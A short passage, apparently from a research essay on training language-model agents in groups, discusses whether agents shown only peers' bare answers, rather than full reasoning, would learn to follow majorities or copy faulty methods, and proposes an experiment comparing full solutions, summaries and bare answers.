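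None of these comparisons included agents that saw only answers. Hao and colleagues found that bare answers gave GPT-4o much of the benefit of full reasoning, but their agents weren't being trained. In a training loop, an agent that sees only its peers' answers could learn when a majority is worth following. It couldn't practise finding mistakes in their reasoning, but it also couldn't pick up a peer's faulty method. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same questions with the same reward, showing some copies full solutions, others summaries and others bare answers, and then testing every copy both alone and in a group.
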